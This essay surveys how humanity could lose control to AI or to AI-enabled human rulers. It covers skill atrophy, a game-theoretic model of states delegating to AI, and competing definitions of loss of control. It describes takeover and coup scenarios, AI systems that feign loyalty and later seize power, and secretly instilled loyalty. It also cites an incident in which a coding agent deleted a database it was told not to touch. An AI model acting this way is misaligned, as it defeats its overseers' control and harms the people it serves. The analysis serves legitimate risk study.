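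People might no longer know how to do the work that AI took over. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. In the model, people learn in proportion to what they already know, so a society that has forgotten nearly everything relearns very slowly. If a skill halves every year while AI does the work, about a thousandth of it is left after ten years. If it grows by 3 per cent a year once people start practising again, they need more than 230 years to regain the rest.

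According to *The enrichment paradox*, this irreversibility emerges from the mathematics and is not assumed. But the rule about learning is itself a doubtful assumption. People can learn from books and recordings, or from any AI they still trust. Medical schools turn beginners into doctors in about ten years, although they need existing doctors to do the teaching. A more serious problem is that people who relearned everything engineers knew in 2026 might still be unable to judge what AI systems were doing in 2050.

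*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would choose it over the AI it already had. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions rely on it and how widely they have lost their own abilities. If only one ministry's staff can no longer draft a budget, it can hire people from another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity as a whole has been resilient because its many parts did not all fail in the same way. A single country that people still ran competently could help the others recover.

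People also need a way to make those in power listen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even autocracies had to educate their people, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a substantial reason why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations. In both countries, people took power from rulers who had once been able to suppress them.

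An AI-run bloc with automated factories and armies would not need people in this way. The one-in-ten chance in the three-state model assumed that a bloc might share power in exchange for human help. If people had no help to offer, the blocs could displace each other every year without bringing people any closer to regaining control.

People might even stop wanting control. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship with sufficiently advanced technology would probably not have to watch or threaten its citizens, because it could design new generations to approve of it. Rival blocs could do the same. Losing the desire for control is more speculative than losing skills or bargaining power, but it would be harder to undo because nobody would be trying to undo it.

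### Why no state withdraws alone

A country that still had the skills and the will to do without AI might be afraid to give it up first. Imagine ten states of equal size that each decide whether to delegate most of their government, economy and army to AI. A state that delegates gains 3 points, because it becomes richer and stronger. But each time a state delegates, every state, including that one, loses 1 point, because people everywhere lose some control over the future.

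| What the ten states do | Result for each state that delegates | Result for each state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All delegate | 3 − 10 = −7 | – |
| One withdraws alone | 3 − 9 = −6 | −9 |
| Four withdraw together | 3 − 6 = −3 | −6 |
| All withdraw | – | 0 |

Every state would prefer joint withdrawal, which gives each 0, to joint delegation, which gives each −7. But a state that withdraws alone gives up a gain of 3 and avoids a loss of only 1, so its result falls from −7 to −9, while the other nine each do slightly better. Whatever the others do, a state gets 2 more by delegating. All ten can therefore stay in a position that none of them likes, without anyone forcing them to.

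A world government that cared equally about all ten states would refuse to delegate, because each state's delegation brings a gain of 3 and a total harm of 10. The states delegate anyway, and end up worse off, because each counts only its own share of the harm.

The states do not all have to withdraw at once, though. If four withdraw together, each gets −6, slightly better than −7. If each of the four believes that the others would abandon the withdrawal without it, none has a reason to drop out, because it would end up back at −7. Two large powers might escape more easily than ten small ones, since each would suffer much of the harm that its own delegation caused.

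Larger agreements are more tempting to break. Once all ten have withdrawn, a state that secretly starts delegating again gets 2 instead of 0. But if the others found out and did the same, it would be back at −7. An agreement can therefore hold without a world government if the members can see what the others are doing.

Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences in the 1970s and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, moved along one place each day and enforced the rules themselves. States have managed something similar with CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

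An agreement to withdraw AI from government would be hard to verify, as would a treaty to slow AI development. A boat in the wrong place is easy to notice, but a government would find it much harder to tell whether a foreign army's orders came from a general or from an AI that the general no longer questioned.

The game also leaves out military conquest. If the nine states that still used AI could invade the one that had withdrawn, that state's payoff might be far lower than −9. States that cared mainly about staying ahead of their rivals would find even a joint withdrawal less attractive if it cost them a lead. But the game also ignores benefits to the state that withdraws first, such as avoiding a disaster that hits the others or showing them that a country can manage without delegating so much to AI.

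Most importantly, the game assumes that people still decide what each state does. It therefore describes how people could gradually lose control, or fail to stop partway, better than it describes what happens afterwards. Once AI systems made these decisions, a state would withdraw only if its AI systems wanted to, and they might not consider the loss of human control bad.

### Signs that recovery is getting harder

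Nobody can measure the chance that humanity would regain control worldwide. The three-state model also treats control as all or nothing, when people might keep it in some countries or institutions and lose it in others. If so, they could watch for local recoveries of control and see whether these were becoming rarer.

One sign that the loss was becoming permanent would be organisations giving work back to people less often after AI had failed at it. A bank that automated its lending might return to human loan officers after a scandal. If banks stopped doing this after equally bad scandals, that would suggest they no longer could, or that it had become too expensive. The total number of reversals would be less informative, because it would also fall if AI made fewer mistakes.

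*The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly practise working without AI. These could also serve as tests. A hospital might record how long its staff took to restore normal service with the AI switched off, and a ministry might time how long its staff took to prepare a budget. If these times grew longer each year, that would be an early warning. The paper also predicts that skills will recover more slowly after AI is gone than they declined while people relied on it. Researchers could test this with small groups long before a whole society was at risk.

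Changes in bargaining power would show up in the share of government revenue that came from taxing AI companies, and in the number of people governments needed to run their police and armies. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes, as a rough measure of whether people can still understand the laws they live under.

Formal rights of appeal would be a less reliable sign. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a public register of objections to AI decisions makes people feel heard and so helps institutions delegate even more to AI. A better measure would be how many decisions changed because someone objected, and whether any of those decisions were important.

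The first country to seriously cut back its use of AI in government or defence would provide the best evidence of how far competition prevents recovery. Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 did not obviously put off investors, but the company kept selling the AI it already had, and a country that withdrew would give up far more. A wider recovery would become more likely if other countries joined it, but if they took its trade and threatened its borders instead, few governments would want to try the same thing.

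## What counts as humanity losing control

People can regain control of the world only if they once had it, and some sceptics doubt that they ever did. Writers on AI also mean different things by "losing control", so two of them can agree on everything that happens in a scenario and still disagree about whether humanity has lost control. Part of the dispute over decisive advantages may therefore be about what the phrase means.

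### Whether anyone has control now

In a comment on Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, one reader argued that people could lose meaningful control without any AI, or group of AIs, gaining a decisive advantage. The reader guessed that the trouble would start when AI progress began to work against meaningful human control, and that any decisive advantage would come later. For example, researchers might all have powerful, obedient AI assistants, and research might go more than ten times faster. The reader had heard no principled plan for controlling what those people and assistants would do collectively.

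Another commenter asked whether any person or group now has the control that people are supposed to lose. If nobody does, "failure to gain control" might be a better name for the risk.

The first commenter accepted this in some cases but suggested considering instead the resources needed to give the world a good chance of having some important property, such as safety from a dangerous technology. On this view, people lose control when the amount needed rises steeply or when no amount would be enough.

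The response was that this depends on who "we" are. No group today can stop a certain kind of research everywhere, at least not without a cataclysm. The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest, but it has a narrow remit and works mainly by controlling access to physical materials. A plan that needs some trusted group to gain a decisive advantage over every possible rival would therefore probably fail. The first commenter answered that a broad group of people already has enough power between them, so nobody needs a new advantage, and that the task is to persuade them to use their power well.

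The cost measure shows that people could still lose something important, even though the sceptic is right that nobody commands humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a dangerous use of AI would cost 1 per cent of the world's income today and 40 per cent in twenty years, because hospitals and food supplies would by then depend on it. People could realistically stop it today, but probably not in twenty years.

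Persuading that broad group may also be hard. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz says he knows of no good solution to that problem and finds all the known options horrible, especially for anyone who rejects every collective method of steering the future.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Most definitions of losing control are about people's control of AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors start instead from the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This excludes winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating, and making the sun rise, since it will rise anyway.

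They think control has four requirements, which the heating in an office can illustrate:

1. Somebody has to be able to choose a temperature, and to choose a different one when circumstances change.
2. The heating needs a working *control loop*, which means that it measures the temperature, decides what to do and does it.
3. The heating needs *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs a system. A heater that is adequate in autumn may be useless in a blizzard.
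4. The parts need sufficiently *aligned* goals. If another manager has set the air conditioning to 16°C, the two machines will work against each other.

AI can undermine these without gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, which may receive more fake evidence than they can check, because AI makes it easy to produce while checking it still takes a lot of work. Such a court can no longer reliably establish what happened, even though no AI is running it. AI can also make people less able to do things themselves. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of the problems after losing it without warning, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it.

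Several parties can lose control at once without anyone gaining it. In late 2025, for example, three companies supplied about 88 per cent of the language models that businesses built into their own software. A fault at one of them could stop work at thousands of firms.

These examples show that control can be lost without anyone winning it, but they fall far short of humanity losing control permanently. By this definition, people lose control whenever they miss a train. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are commonplace and say that one must always ask who has lost control, and at what level. Their example is the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Even once the ship was certain to sink, the passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

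A swamped court is closer to a failure in one part of society than to humanity losing control. Institutions can often recover, though they give something up to do so. When AI-written papers overwhelmed one large online archive of research, it stopped considering computer science surveys that had not passed peer review. This gave it back some control over quality but made it less open.

### What humanity wants

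Humanity's goals are harder to identify than a court's. Humanity has no central authority, and Chin and colleagues think its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. But it can still behave as if it had a control loop. For example, scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. This partly answers the commenter who asked whether anyone has control, since people have controlled some things that affect the whole planet without anyone being in charge of it.

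The definition has a weakness when applied to humanity because it allows observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour. Mathematicians, for instance, have never voted to discover mathematical truths, but that is plainly one of their goals as a group. If observers inferred all of humanity's goals this way, humanity would seem to be in control whatever happened. Even if it had handed its armies to AI, it would appear to have wanted to do so.

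A better test is whether the outcome would change if people came to want something different. A bus passenger may arrive where they hoped to go, but they don't control the bus, because it wouldn't change course if they wanted to go somewhere else. Chin and colleagues similarly require that people be able to change their goals as well as set them.

Even this test could miss a loss of control if AI shaped what people wanted. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues, whose work the same paper cites, ran an experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. If AI chose most of what people read, they might never ask to take back control.

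Parents, priests and newspapers have always shaped what people want, so influence alone cannot count as a loss of control. The influence would have to be so strong that people could no longer notice or resist it. A shift in attitudes among users of one website is much weaker than that.

People might also give up control deliberately. Some writers want AI to be humanity's successor, and a majority might one day agree with them. A free vote to hand over the future would be an exercise of control, but the voters could not reverse it if they later changed their minds.

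### Living well without a say

According to Chin and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In *domination*, AI systems exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

People can suffer one of these without the others. If AI systems decided the direction of the world and gave everyone a comfortable life, people would be disenfranchised but might have more of what they wanted than anyone has today. In the collapse that Kasirzadeh imagines, AI incapacitates people by helping to wreck the power grids and markets they rely on, but does not then decide the future. Robot police that enforce a dictator's orders arguably dominate the population, although a human still decides what happens to the country.

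Much of the disagreement about decisive advantages comes from mixing up different kinds of lost control. Someone who thinks of losing control as domination will look for an actor strong enough to dominate everyone. Disenfranchisement doesn't require such an actor, because people can lose their say through many separate decisions to rely on AI. Incapacitation doesn't require one either, because breaking the things people depend on takes much less power than ruling them.

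### How officials and safety researchers draw the line

For Apollo Research's playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They placed these 12 on two scales that matter to emergency planners. *Severity* is how many people an event harms and how badly, and *persistence* is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing.

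| Degree of loss | What happens | Threshold | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deviation** | An AI does limited harm, and people can easily stop it. | Less than about $1.4 billion of damage | 0 |
| **Bounded loss of control** | An AI does great harm, and people can contain it only with difficulty. | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| **Strict loss of control** | The harm is as severe as possible, and nobody can ever contain it. | An existential catastrophe | 4 |

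The lower threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it did at least $1 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. All four scenarios at the existential level end in human extinction, and the largest damage estimate on their chart is about $550 trillion.

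They do not count a deviation as a real loss of control. One of their examples of a deviation is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being explicitly told not to change anything. But they think some deviations could be early warnings of something worse.

The scheme works better for disasters than for a slow loss of influence. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a brief disaster that does great economic damage from a permanent change that does little. Gradual disempowerment might do no economic damage for decades, because the economy could grow throughout. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

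Persistence is also different from permanence. They compare stopping the harm to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. People might stop an AI within a week but never recover what they had lost.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the closest thing to an official definition, which requires that AI systems be outside anyone's control and that recovery be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". If people could stop a runaway AI only by shutting down half the world's data centres, they would have a clear path, so this might not have counted under the 2025 definition. It would count under the 2026 one because the shutdown would be extremely costly.

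The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses a broader definition. It refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not mention how hard recovery would be. Read literally, this includes the incident in which a coding agent deleted the database, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include anything so minor.

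The international definition covers AI systems that are outside anyone's control. In the early stages of gradual disempowerment, every AI system might still have an owner who could redirect it or switch it off. The definition would not apply then, even if most people had lost nearly all their influence. It would apply only if the owners later became unable to direct the systems and could not regain control without enormous losses.

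### When a few people take over

The same word excludes a takeover by humans. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. AI systems that obeyed only one leader could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whom even a dictator needs today.

This might happen without anybody planning it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival quickly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which comes first. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it.

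A coup could also begin inside an AI company. Its chief executive could tell the company's AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them were running an army. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

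If the country was far enough ahead in AI, its new rulers could dominate the world. They could then use AI to pursue their aims indefinitely, and might replace even their closest allies with machines.

Humanity can lose control even if AI obeys. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, points out that a dictatorship can be "perfectly human-in-command", with ministries supervising an AI that is dangerous because it "obeys too well".

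Human control, in the working sense, requires that people be able to decide what they want for the world and bring it about. If ten people rule everyone else, more than eight billion people can no longer do this. Humanity would still be in control if control by any human being were enough, but few people would say that a country's citizens control it because their dictator is one of them.

A small minority has ruled most people for much of history. If minority rule is enough for humanity to lose control, then humanity rarely had control before democracy spread. However, earlier rulers depended on their subjects and competed with one another, so their subjects could influence and sometimes replace them. A world ruler with a loyal AI army would not depend on subjects or compete with other rulers.

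It is therefore clearest to say that people collectively have lost control in this case, but to other people rather than to AI. Chin and colleagues allow for this because they hold that a government can gain control at its people's expense. The distinction matters in practice because solving alignment would make it much harder for AI to take over by itself, but could help a would-be dictator by making AI more obedient.

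The rulers' control might not last. Forethought warns that people could carry out a coup with AI systems that pretended to be loyal and later seized power themselves. A ruler who relied on AI for all their information and advice might also remain in command only in name.

Humanity could also lose control without everyone falling under the same ruler. Suppose small groups used AI to seize power separately in each of the world's countries, and none became strong enough to conquer the others. No group would have a decisive advantage over the world, but almost everyone would be left without a say in its future. If each group could keep its own population powerless indefinitely, most people would have lost control for good. They would have lost it to other people rather than to AI, so someone concerned only with loss of control to AI could consistently exclude this case.

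### Four scenarios under four definitions

The following table assumes that people survive in every scenario and that the change is permanent. The AI systems ignore human orders in the two AI takeovers, but keep obeying whoever owns or commands them in the other two scenarios.

| Scenario | Chin and colleagues | Bales | Stix and colleagues | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
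| **One AI takes over** | People can no longer set and achieve their most important goals. | Domination and disenfranchisement | Strict, if permanent powerlessness destroys humanity's potential | Loss of control |
| **Several AIs take over together** | The same | The same | The same | Loss of control |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | People lose control of society's direction but perhaps not of their daily lives. | Disenfranchisement, and incapacitation if people cannot meet their needs | Outside the study | No loss of control while owners can still direct their systems |
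| **A human group takes over** | The rulers gain control and most people lose it. | Domination and disenfranchisement by people, though his terms describe AI | Outside the scheme, because the AI obeys its commanders | No loss of control |

Under each definition, people lose control in both takeovers by AI, regardless of how many AIs are involved. The definitions differ on gradual disempowerment and the human takeover, where the AI systems do as they are told. Someone who uses the international definition can deny that people have lost control in either case, while someone who uses Chin and colleagues' definition can say that they have, even if the two agree on everything that happened.

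That part of the dispute disappears once both sides say who has lost control, over what, and to whom. The disagreement about whether anyone has control today disappears too, since the world can respond to what people want even if nobody is in charge of it. The same clarification resolves the disagreement about Carlsmith's wider use of "decisive advantage", which includes AIs that could overpower people by acting separately.

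Other disagreements are about what would happen. The two commenters on Carlsmith's essay could adopt the same definition and still disagree about whether enough powerful people would act together in time. Kulveit and colleagues could likewise agree with Davidson on what disempowerment means but not on whether the owners of obedient AI would let competition displace them. A shared definition also wouldn't settle whether people could ever reverse the loss.

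People also disagree about how much human control matters in itself. Suppose AI gave everyone a long and pleasant life in a world whose direction no human could change. Some people would consider this a catastrophe, and others would gladly accept it. Those who would accept it still have good reason to guard against hostile AI and dictators, but much less reason to keep people in jobs that obedient AI could do better. For those who consider it a catastrophe, keeping people in armies, courts and ministries might be worth a considerable loss of efficiency.
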